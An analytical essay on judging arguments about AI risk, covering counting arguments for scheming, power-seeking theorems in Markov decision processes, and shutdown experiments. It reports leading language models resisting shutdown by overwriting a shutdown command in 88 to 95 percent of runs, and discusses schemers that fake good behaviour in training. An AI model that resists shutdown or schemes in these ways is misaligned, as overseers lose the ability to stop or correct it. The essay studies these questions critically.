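In the discussion below *My research methodology*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a story is good enough to make him look for a new method. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until something shows otherwise. Shah worried that a critic could then object to every method with the same story, in which the designers overlook some situation, the AI has learned a rule that fails in it, and disaster follows. Christiano answered that a story has to explain how the AI is thinking and why this leads it to do harm, and that he keeps adding details until he either finds a contradiction or becomes convinced that the rest could be filled in. He agreed that deciding when to stop takes judgement. Shah still did not think he could apply Christiano's method himself, which is a limitation because two careful people might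 disagree about whether a story is good enough.

Christiano's low bar fits his aim of finding a method that works in the worst case, whatever neural networks turn out to learn. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method suited to human-level AI could stop working soon after AI reaches that level, before there is time to develop another. They also expect to work faster by focusing on the worst case, since thinking of one possible failure is often easier than finding out how a system behaves in practice.

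In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the AI researcher Abram Demski pointed out that people can play the same game with probabilities. If the builder claims only that a plan will probably work, an improbable failure does not refute the claim, but the builder must state the assumption that makes the failure improbable. Suppose a plan works as long as at least one of several fair coins lands heads, and the breaker objects that they could all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if failure would be catastrophic. With billions of coins, the builder can ignore it. Demski also warned that if one improbable counterexample suggests many more like it, their total probability may be too high to dismiss.

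A reader who confuses the two standards will mistake possible failures for forecasts. Demski's example is wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task. According to Demski, the argument is that rewards alone cannot rule this out, because an AI that cares about the task and one that cares about the signal can earn the same rewards in training. But someone who reads a lot of AI safety research could easily conclude that researchers confidently expect wireheading from any system trained by reward.

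Alex Turner, another AI researcher, objected that the game pushes people to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are designing strange schemes that have little to do with real systems. For example, a breaker says that an AI trained by reward to approach diamonds might learn to value the reward signal, and the players conclude that simple reward training is hopeless. Turner would rather run experiments to find out which training conditions produce that result. Demski replied that the builder is free to test the doubtful assumption in this way and report back. Turner accepted that his complaint was about how he remembered people playing the game. They still disagreed about how much people can learn about much more capable systems from experiments on present ones, and Demski admitted to a bias against relying on such experiments.

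### The objection that the models are unrealistic

Christiano's stories often involve a neural network that simulates physics or draws logical deductions from a list of axioms. Real networks are far messier, and he reported that many people therefore doubt the stories are useful. In the vault example, Christiano and colleagues similarly assumed that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, although they expected any real predictor to use a jumble of methods.

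Christiano gave two main reasons for not being troubled by this. He thought powerful networks would probably take many steps that resemble deduction or physical modelling, even if they also did other things. He also knew of no safety method that works *because* a network is complicated. In a bigger and messier network, it is more likely that some part has a given desirable property, such as being easy to understand, but less likely that every part has it. If a method works for simple reasoning but fails for complex reasoning, researchers can start with the simple cases and move on to harder ones.

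This is a good defence of the worst-case standard, but a much weaker defence of any claim about what will happen. If a method is supposed to be safe whatever the network learns, a network that reasons with a Bayes net is a legitimate test, however unlikely it is. But a builder who claims only that the method is safe for the networks gradient descent actually produces can fairly ask for evidence that gradient descent produces anything like that network.

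### Parallel arguments

A critic can also attack the form of an argument by using the same form to reach a conclusion that everyone knows is false. In the comments on *My research methodology*, some people argued that we should expect serious misalignment by default, because strongly pursuing almost any goal leads to it. One commenter replied that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet newly finished bridges almost always stay up. Engineers do not choose designs at random, so we can infer little about the bridges they build from the fact that most possible designs would fail.

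The usual defence is to find a relevant difference between the two cases. Another commenter answered that people know how to design a bridge that stands, but nobody can yet produce a comparable design for a safe superintelligence. Even if that is right, the bridge example shows that "most possible designs fail" is not enough to predict failure. The defender has had to add a premise about the designers' knowledge, and that premise now needs support.

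### Belrose and Pope's parallel

The best-known use of this test in AI safety concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* presents a counting argument, an inference from what most possible goals are like to what an actual AI will probably be like. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) compares it to an argument about overfitting, which occurs when a neural network handles its training examples well but fails on new ones.

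| | Scheming | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Few good outcomes | An AI that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward. | A network that generalizes has to compute fairly specific answers to new examples. |
| Many bad outcomes | A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward. | A network that overfits can do almost anything on new examples. |
| Conclusion | Other things equal, expect training to produce a schemer. | Other things equal, expect training to produce a network that overfits. |

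The conclusion about overfitting is false. Belrose and Pope take an example from Caballero and colleagues (2022), who trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The training set had 992 problems, so there are 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ways to assign a sum to every pair that get all the training problems right. An assignment picked at random from these would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any given remaining problem right. Yet trained networks do learn to answer problems they have not seen.

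Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on other data, and produced some that were almost perfect on the training set but no better than chance on new examples. This rules out a defender's possible reply that networks are unable to overfit this badly. Ordinary training avoided these bad networks even though many of them lay close to the good one it found.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, under which we give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favor any of them. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If the only possibilities are "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a 50 percent chance. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with a classic puzzle. We draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then a random straight line between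 two points on the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the line. It is 1/3 if we pick the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

Belrose and Pope considered rescuing the argument about scheming by saying that indifference might be legitimate for whatever is most fundamental in explaining a system. If an AI had a separate slot for its goal, and the goal explained everything else it did, we could spread our probability evenly over goals without doing so over behavior. They objected that developers get better results by training a network as a whole, which gives no reason to expect such a slot, and that talk of goals mostly summarizes patterns of behavior. Carlsmith disagreed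 that goals are mostly a summary. A person who books a flight because they want to go to New York has a represented goal that helps explain the booking, and an advanced AI might have such goals too.

Belrose and Pope concluded that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI systems is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

### Replies from Carlsmith, Hubinger and Byrnes

Carlsmith had presented that version of the argument but did not rely on it. He preferred what he called a hazy counting argument: there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless there is some reason to think it won't happen. He agreed that similar reasoning would once have given real weight to overfitting, and saw nothing wrong with that. Experts had in fact expected overfitting. Belrose and Pope themselves noted that before the rise of deep learning,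 people commonly expected a model with more adjustable numbers than data points to overfit.

Carlsmith argued that the failed prediction should not change our minds much, using the example of a man named Bob. If all we know is that Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, a Chinese restaurant is a sensible guess. Then we learn that on another day Bob went golfing, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Guessing from the number of venues would have been wrong about his leisure, but we would still guess that he ate Chinese food. We would need evidence about his taste in food to change that guess. Carlsmith likewise asked what networks that generalize have in common that schemers lack. It can't simply be consistency between training and testing, since a schemer pursues the same goal in both.

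The comparison with Bob underrates the evidence, because neural networks have generalized on many tasks. A closer comparison would be a man who had ignored the number of restaurants of each kind when choosing where to eat on hundreds of outings. The number of Chinese restaurants would then be a poor guide to where he had dinner, but it would not follow that he almost certainly ate at some other kind of restaurant.

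Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had made counting arguments himself, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs or network settings that produce functions, not the functions themselves, meaning complete assignments of outputs to inputs. Suppose that every program is a string of 100 binary digits, that a program for drawing a straight line needs 20 of them, and that a program for memorizing a set of points on the line needs 60. The remaining digits can take any value, so 2^80 programs draw the line and only 2^40 memorize the points, a ratio of about a trillion to one. This way of counting predicts that networks will generalize, so their success at generalizing is no longer evidence against it.

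Belrose answered that the new count builds in a strong preference for short programs and that there is no reason to expect reasoning about idealized computers to carry over to neural networks. Hubinger partly answered this by explaining that he was using the idealized case to expose a mistake in reasoning, and he agreed that researchers do not understand the settings of real networks well enough to count them properly.

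Counting programs does not necessarily favor honest AI either. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued that "the goal is", followed by whatever random digits are in memory, is a shorter description than "the goal is helpfulness" and covers far more cases. He was assuming an AI already capable of deception, which could earn high reward with almost any goal by giving the right answers until training ended. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong who had given Belrose and Pope's essay a score of +9 lowered it to +1 because of Byrnes's comment.

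Another exchange in the same discussion concerned the broader claim that developers should not expect an AI to end up with the goal they intended, because it could do well in training with many other goals. One commenter objected that similar reasoning would wrongly rule out image classifiers and helpful assistants. The commenter cited an agent that learned to run to the right in a video game because the coin it was supposed to collect was always on the right. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training games was enough to correct this, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted the altered games. Byrnes replied that scheming was far beyond that agent's abilities.

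### Whether the parallel holds

The parallel with overfitting succeeds against the step from "there are more schemers" to "expect a schemer", because a step of the same form led to a false prediction about overfitting. To avoid the parallel, a defender has to weight the possibilities by how likely training is to produce them, as Hubinger does. The argument then depends on what gradient descent tends to find, and nobody in the dispute claimed to know that in enough detail to settle it.

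But the parallel does not support a probability of 0.1 percent. It is an undercutting defeater, so it removes one reason to expect scheming without giving a reason to expect its absence. Belrose and Pope need their separate claims about training to provide that reason, and they gave those claims only briefly. They argued, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behavior dramatically when it sees subtle signs that it can escape. Developers also discover overfitting by testing a network on new examples, but a successful schemer would pass those tests. The evidence that networks generalize therefore counts less against scheming than against overfitting.

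*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a position between the two sides, holding that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers actually train AI. One of its examples comes from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce legs, yet evolution made legs common because they were useful. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that favors harmless AI as reliably as evolution favored legs. When a commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare on almost any way of counting, the author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments".

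### A checklist for counterexamples

1. Does the case fall within the claim? Check the quantifier and any conditions, such as Omohundro's "unless explicitly counteracted".
2. Is the case coherent? Add details until it contradicts itself or a known fact. If it does, see whether a weaker version survives.
3. Is it likely enough to matter? Against "this method is safe in the worst case", any coherent and plausible failure counts. Against "this method is probably safe", estimate the probability of the failure and of others like it.
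4. Can a small change of wording remove the problem at no real cost? If so, the counterexample hits only the wording. A defender who needs only "most agents" loses nothing by giving up "any agent".
5. Does the case make one premise false? Then it hits that premise. See whether the argument works with a weaker one, and whether the conclusion has other support.
6. Are all the premises true and the conclusion false? If the argument was supposed to be valid, it isn't, and it needs another premise. If it was defeasible, ask whether the case is a rare exception or typical of the cases that matter.
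7. Is the claim itself false in the case, even after fair rewording? Then the counterexample hits the claim, and better premises will not save it. A parallel argument can't do this, because it tests only the step from premises to conclusion.

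## Checking whether a theorem proves the claim it is cited for

Counterexamples and parallel arguments can remove support from a claim, but they cannot establish one. Some researchers have tried to establish instrumental convergence by proving theorems. They replace the loose words of the informal argument with defined terms, state their assumptions, and derive a conclusion. If the proof is correct, anyone who accepts the assumptions must also accept the conclusion.

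Formalizing an argument also fixes the definitions of terms like "power" and "most goals", so a critic can check whether their meaning changes partway through. A proof also has to state conditions that an informal writer might not think to mention, such as whether an agent can reach the same place by two routes. But a theorem is only about the objects in its model. Anyone who cites it as evidence about AI also needs the premise that the model resembles real machines in the ways that matter, which no proof inside the model can establish. The reasons for that premise are informal and can be defeated in the same ways as other informal arguments.

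### Turner and colleagues' theorem

The best-known theorem of this kind comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), whose lead author is the Alex Turner who complained about speculative dangers in the builder-breaker game. The paper uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems with rewards. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, and the current state and the agent's chosen action determine how likely each next state is. A reward function assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent collects whenever it is in that state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures how patient the agent is, since a reward t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as the same reward today. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy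 is one that no other policy beats in expected total discounted reward. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They take a probability distribution over reward functions and define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward an agent can expect starting from s, and E is the average over the reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent already has and can't affect. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

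Suppose, for example, that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The power of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighboring state and stay there, the power of its current state is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With three such states to choose from, the power is 3/4.

The main result compares two actions. Suppose the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after the other, once we relabel some states. Then the action that leaves more futures open tends to give the agent more power. It also tends to be optimal, provided the agent has no other way to reach the states in question. This holds for every discount rate.

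Here "tends to" means "for most reward functions," and "most" has a technical definition. A reward function can be permuted by reassigning its rewards among the states. Action A is better than action B for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favor A as favor B. A tie therefore satisfies the definition, although Turner and colleagues also give conditions under which the reverse claim, that B is better than A for most reward functions, is false.

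A small example shows why the result is true. Suppose an agent can settle in any of four states, shutdown and three rooms, and is so patient that it cares only about the reward where it settles. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 4 in six of these permutations, or one quarter. From each of these six, we can make three permutations in which a room is best by swapping shutdown's reward with that of one of the rooms. The general proof relies on swaps like these.

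Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man. If a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while going right leaves thousands of states the player could end up in. A patient agent will avoid going left for most reward functions, including the many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

The theorem is not true by definition, because an action can give an agent more power without being the best action for most goals. In an example from the appendix, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going northeast to one with a power of 2/3. Yet with random rewards, going north is optimal only one third of the time. The northern state leads to three final destinations, but two of them can also be reached from the northeastern state, and going north is a detour for an agent that wants either of those.

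### From the model to AI

To use the theorem as evidence for instrumental convergence, we have to connect each term in the model with something in the informal claim.

| Informal claim | In the model | What still needs an argument |
|---|---|---|
| A capable agent | An optimal policy | Real agents are close enough to optimal for the result to carry over. |
| Its goal | A reward for each state | Trained agents have goals of this form. |
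| Power | Average ability to earn future reward | More of this ability for AI means less for people. |
| Most goals | At least half of the permutations that favor either side | Training does not strongly favor the others. |

Turner and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They wrote that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that agents in real tasks usually see only part of the state. They also noted that counting permutations gives each one equal weight, although designers try to specify good rewards and some permutations may be more likely than others. Their suggestion that patient optimal agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense was explicitly a conjecture. Anyone who cites the paper as proof that AI will seize power is claiming more than they did.

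### Ten harmless states

Thorstad, whose three-part analysis of instrumental convergence appeared earlier, has three objections to using the theorem in an argument for catastrophe. The small count can illustrate one of them. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with ten harmless states, in each of which the machine counts sheep in a slightly different way. The agent can move among the ten but never leave them. With the three rooms, it now has 13 places to settle. If their rewards are all different, the highest one belongs to a harmless state in 10 of every 13 permutations, or about 77 percent. By the same reasoning that led us to expect resistance to shutdown, we should now expect most agents to settle in the harmless states.

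Thorstad calls his version Dreamland and makes it large enough to contain a copy of everything the agent could do in the rooms. He thinks defenders of the theorem then have two options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger has an easy solution, because we could build a Dreamland and tell the agents about it. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are much alike and would value them similarly. He has considerable sympathy for this reply, but defenders who make it give up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

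The Dreamland example shows that the result depends on how finely we divide the outcomes, just as the chance of drawing a long line across a circle depends on how we choose the line. If the agent gives all ten dream states the same reward, there are again only four rewards, and the harmless group wins a quarter of the time. Dreamland would probably not work as an engineering solution, because an agent that stays in the outside world can count sheep there too, so its options outside may well include a copy of Dreamland's options and many others.

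A defender therefore has to say which differences between states an agent is likely to care about. A running machine can plausibly bring about many more such differences than a sleeping one. An agent that wants money or scientific discoveries, for example, will care about many differences between outcomes in the outside world and none between outcomes in Dreamland. But this is an assumption about the agent's goals that the theorem does not include.

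### The premise and the permutations

Thorstad also objects that the theorem supports a different premise from the one in doubt, which is catastrophic goal pursuit, the claim that many agents will have dangerous aims. An obvious reply to Carlsmith's argument is that people could switch off any system that tried to disempower them. That reply is weaker if most agents avoid shutdown, but this matters only once there are agents with dangerous aims.

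Thorstad rejects two natural ways to extend the result. One is to argue that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take everything it can, so that it can do more and nobody can stop it. But an agent may value open options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe, and disempowering people might close some options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which can seek power without destroying every competitor.

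The fact that the theorem is about power does not show that AI would be bad for us. The theorem is about what Bales called power-to, which means being in a good position to achieve one's goal. An agent that wants to save the whales also seeks this kind of power. Whether people lose anything depends on the agent's goal, and Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet understand when power-seeking policies disempower others.

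Thorstad's remaining objection is about the permutations. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will choose shutdown. Swapping its rewards around produces many agents that would not, but this agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. The permutations matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those other sets of values. (Thorstad calls the permutations "involutions", which only swap states in pairs. The theorem counts all permutations, but this makes no difference to his objection.)

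Thorstad compares this with his own values when he meets an old lady who needs help crossing the street. Suppose he values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 permutations of these values across the four actions, 18 would have him commit a crime, but that doesn't mean he narrowly escaped becoming a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the proportion of permutations that lead to crime without making him any more dangerous. How likely he was to become a criminal depends on how he came to have his values, which the model does not represent.

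Thorstad (2024) called this feature "designer neutrality" in an earlier version of *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. If we assume nothing about the people who build a system, we learn at most that they should use some judgement. That is a fair limit on the theorem. Thorstad also claims that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect training to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity, but this is a prediction about training and needs its own evidence. The old lady is safe because human upbringing usually produces people who wouldn't rob her, and we have much less experience training machines.

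### Gallow's random desires

A different formal approach begins with the agent's desires. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He follows Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Sia's desires assign a number to each possible "world", meaning a complete way history might go. Gallow draws these numbers at random. Before the draw, every world has the same expected value, each number is as likely to be a given amount above that value as below it, and knowing one world's number doesn't help predict another's. He then asks whether rationality alone makes some choices more likely than others.

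Given any two plans, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more options, some can still be more likely than others to be Sia's top choice, and Gallow finds three such biases.

Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act is certain to produce one world, its expected value is the value of that world, which may be very high or very low. If an act could produce many worlds, its expected value is an average of their values, which tends to be closer to the middle. When the values come from a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected value is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. This is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds, and 0.5 for an even lottery among four. A wider spread makes an act more likely to be the best option and also more likely to be the worst. The bias can be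 small. In Gallow's example with three acts, their chances of being chosen are 38, 33 and 29 percent, compared with 33 percent each if there were no bias.

There is also a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and later choose between prizes a and b, or change her desires so that she will choose a. If she keeps them, she can choose the world she prefers of two, one with a and one with b. If she changes them, she gets a third world, with a and the new desires. When the values of the three worlds come from the same distribution, the probability that the best is one of the first two is 2/3. Bostrom had predicted this bias, and Gallow thinks the reasoning carries over to many other decisions. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a later paper, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Both claims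 can be right, since a bias in many decisions is much weaker than a requirement.

The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose there are ten prizes, one a day, and each day Sia can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait. The first prize is her favorite with probability 1/10, so she waits on the first day with probability 9/10. This is essentially the same calculation that made shutdown unattractive.

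Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better reasoning, better technology or more resources, all of which are on Bostrom's list. Even the bias towards further choices can work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Other things equal, she will probably play, because playing may lead to more choices.

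He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very few will choose either. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

### Single plans and groups of plans

Some of the best objections to this result came in comments on a draft that Gallow posted as *Instrumental Convergence?*. One commenter described a world in which an agent can spend its early moves on technology and resources and use the extra control later, and thought that most agents with random desires would do so. Gallow replied that two opposing biases apply here. Plans that begin by gaining options are favored because there are more of them, but their results may be harder to predict, which counts against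 them. He had no idea which bias would be stronger, but he repeated that any two plans are evenly matched.

The commenter answered that comparing single plans does not settle which first step is likely. Suppose Sia has ten plans and nine of them begin by improving her technology. If each plan is equally likely to be the best, no plan is favored over another, but there is a 90% chance that the best one begins by improving her technology. Instrumental convergence is a claim about how good plans tend to begin, so comparing single plans does not refute it.

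To remove both of Gallow's competing biases, the commenter suggested a world with no uncertainty, in which improving technology makes each later action change the world more but does not change the number of available actions. The commenter thought most agents would still improve their technology first.

Whether agents with random desires would tend to favor technology depends on how we draw the desires. In a world without uncertainty, each complete plan produces one history. If every history gets an independent random value, each plan is equally likely to be best, so the chance that the best plan begins with technology is the share of plans that begin with it. Technology gains a further advantage if desires have more structure, for example if an agent mainly cares how the world ends up and stronger actions let it reach end states that it otherwise couldn't. The commenter acknowledged that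 the result depends somewhat on how the desires are distributed.

Another commenter criticized the independence assumption itself, because agents will usually value similar worlds similarly. This is surely true of people, since somebody who wants a cure for cancer usually still wants it if an extra leaf falls in a distant forest. The commenter agreed with Gallow's conclusion but rejected his argument, and held that the only non-arbitrary way to weight goals is by how likely our training methods are to produce them. Gallow answered a similar complaint by saying that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could find, and that anyone who prefers another should state it. That is a reasonable thing to ask of people who claim that "most" goals lead to power-seeking. But his negative findings are about the one distribution he chose, and they do not show that agents with more structured desires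 would be indifferent to resources.

### Turner changes his reading

Turner's own criticism of his theorem may be the most revealing. The AI researcher Richard Ngo also criticized an early version of the theory in an online discussion, arguing that people should not be thinking about optimal policies at all. He said the optimal design for a human, judged by reproductive success, would probably involve being born with vast amounts of knowledge, which does not help predict what people do. He also pointed out that he knew almost nothing about the optimal way to play the video game StarCraft but could still predict that AlphaStar, an AI that plays it, would not take over the world.

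Turner replied that studying optimal agents was a useful simplification, like a physicist treating a cow as a sphere. Once we understand the simple case, we can ask which differences from the real one matter. He also argued that we can sometimes rule out certain actions without knowing exactly what a capable agent will do. He could not predict how the chess champion Garry Kasparov would open a game, but he was confident that Kasparov would not let himself be checkmated in two moves. Similarly, a reasonably capable agent does not have to be optimal to avoid shutdown if it can see that it will do better by staying on.

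Turner and colleagues had themselves described an odd consequence of assuming optimality. Under some policy you buy the winning lottery ticket, so by their definition you have the power to win the lottery. They proposed a second definition of power for agents that know only some of the available policies.

Ngo's more important objection was about goals. A system may learn to pursue something other than its training reward, as in goal misgeneralization, or may learn rules of conduct without making long-term plans. The goals agents learn may therefore look nothing like a random selection of reward functions. Thorstad later made a related argument that agents with minds sophisticated enough to overpower humanity are poorly described as simple reward seekers.

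Turner later wrote in a comment that Ngo had been "very right" and that failing to listen had been a serious error that made his own work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are interesting, but he now reads them as being about the utility functions an agent uses internally to make plans. The proofs are the same under both readings, but the premise connecting them to AI is different. Instead of assuming that training makes agents nearly optimal at earning reward, we have to assume that it gives them a suitable kind of internal utility function and that they plan according to it.

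### Theorems about trained agents

Other theorems bring the model closer to real systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. It proves similar results for a wide range of "retargetable" decision procedures, roughly those that can be redirected from one kind of outcome to another by changing the goal. These include agents that settle for a good enough outcome. The result weakens the objection about optimality, but it still needs an assumption about which goals the procedure will receive.

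Krakovna and Kramár, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), accounted for training. They considered all the goals that fit the rewards an agent received during training, and assumed that the agent learns one of them. Under some simplifying assumptions, they proved that the agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can either shut down or continue. The training rewards do not determine how much the agent values states it never visited, so we can permute the values of those states without contradicting the training rewards.

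This answers part of Thorstad's complaint about permutations, because the alternative goals are no longer arbitrary rearrangements. Each of them would have fitted the same training. But training may still favor some of these goals over others. An agent that has learned to accept shutdown in many familiar situations might well accept it in a new one, even though many goals that fit the training would lead it to refuse. To rule this out, a defender needs evidence about how neural networks generalize, which the counting argument about scheming also lacked. Thorstad also notes that this theorem, like the original one, is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not about seeking power over people.

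### The dispute over the space of plans

Some people think they can avoid these assumptions about goals by counting plans instead. Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, asks us to pick a random plan from all the plans anyone could write down, weighting each by its length. We know only that the plan would achieve something extremely ambitious, such as inventing a way to run a fast simulation of a human brain. Bensinger expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. He concludes that the danger comes from the task itself, not from some special feature of the agent.

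Turner's reply, *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, distinguishes two claims that people often treat as one. Instrumental convergence is about most goals, whereas Bensinger's claim, which Turner calls success-conditioned convergence, is about most plans that succeed at one hard task. Both need an assumption about AI psychology, by which Turner means anything that affects how a system works out what to do next.

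Suppose the best dangerous plan for a task has a 90 percent chance of success, and the best safe plan has a 60 percent chance. Turner calls the difference of 30 percentage points the alignment tax, the chance of success lost by insisting on safety. Its size is a fact about the world, but whether an AI accepts the loss depends on how the AI chooses plans. One system might accept the lower chance or keep looking for a better safe plan, while another takes the dangerous plan. The danger would be entirely in the task only if the task had no safe solution. Bensinger's weighting by length does not avoid the problem, since it is itself an assumption about which plans an AI is likely to choose. Turner allows that a weaker claim may be true, namely that training a system hard for success could produce a psychology that selects dangerous plans, partly because there are so many of them.

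A commenter on Turner's *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* objected that a count can be a good explanation even when the selection process matters in principle. Suppose two equal containers of gas have an open door between them, and you want to close it when more than 55 percent of the particles are on one side. With only 10,000 particles, the chance of this at any given moment is less than one in a billion billion. A device that tracked every particle and moved the door extremely fast could do it, so in principle the outcome depends on how you operate the door. But if you fail, the best explanation is still that hardly any arrangements of the particles are so uneven. The commenter thought that "most successful plans kill everyone" might similarly be a good first explanation of an AI disaster, but took no firm position on whether it is and argued only that Turner had not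 ruled it out.

Turner partly disagreed. He maintained that it is wrong to blame the space of plans *instead of* how we select from it, and that how much selection matters depends on the task and its alignment tax.

The gas example works because we know that moving, colliding particles soon mix thoroughly and that an ordinary door does nothing to sort them. We can therefore treat every arrangement as about equally likely. For the example to support Bensinger, we would need a similar reason to think that training does little to sort safe plans from dangerous ones. Developers try to make training sort them, as someone might use a particle-tracking door to sort gas, but we don't know how well their methods work on systems capable of the tasks Bensinger has in mind.

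## Using experiments as evidence for a general claim

The theorems leave open which goals training actually produces. Experiments on trained models bear on this more directly, and researchers have run many in which a language model has a chance to avoid shutdown, deceive people or break rules. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls the inference from such results to future agents the Empirical Argument. In slightly condensed form:

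1. Some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Therefore, without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations.
3. Therefore, without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably resist shutdown when their actions would lead to existential catastrophe.

Claim 1 requires only a few well-documented cases, provided the models were resisting and not just confused about what to do. Claim 2 also requires a reason to think that the cause of the behavior will be present in later systems, which developers will train differently. The phrase "without substantial intervention" makes this easier to show, because it sets aside any special effort to remove the behavior. Claim 3 requires the cause to keep operating when the stakes are enormous. Many people ignore a fire alarm when they think it is a drill,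 but hardly anyone does when they can see flames. Thorstad expects even opponents of the argument to accept claims 1 and 2, and his own doubts are about claim 3.

### The shutdown experiment

Thorstad considers the study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) the most comprehensive. They gave thirteen leading models a list of math problems, and each model had to run a short program to get the next problem. Partway through, each model received a message that running the program again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, which it could do by overwriting the shutdown command.

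According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. He does not find this surprising, since the researchers had told the models to complete a task and gave them no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced resistance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When the researchers added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time. An instruction that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced this to 2 percent.

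Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance can arise and be difficult to eliminate in some leading systems and situations. This conclusion is close to claim 1, and their figures support it. The figures also show that changing a prompt's wording can change the rate of resistance by almost 100 percentage points, so the rate in any one version of the experiment is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

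### Unclear instructions as the cause

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, rebuilt the experiment to find out why the models resisted. They started with Gemini 2.5 Pro and read its chain of thought, the working text that a model of this kind writes before it acts. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a run as compliant only if the model's very next action was to request the next problem and so trigger the shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives these results, each from 1,000 runs:

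| Version of the experiment | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| The prompt warns of a possible shutdown message and asks the model to comply | 84% |
| The prompt adds that shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, and explains how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it after the machine is wiped | 100% |
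| Original prompt, but the shutdown message arrives only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

In the version with a simple warning, whenever the model failed to comply, it reasoned about how to complete the task or at least save the work before the shutdown. The clearer instructions also removed the resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the instructions had been ambiguous. The same user had given the models two orders without making clear which took priority. A drive to survive should have been most visible when the model faced replacement, but it did not appear in that case.

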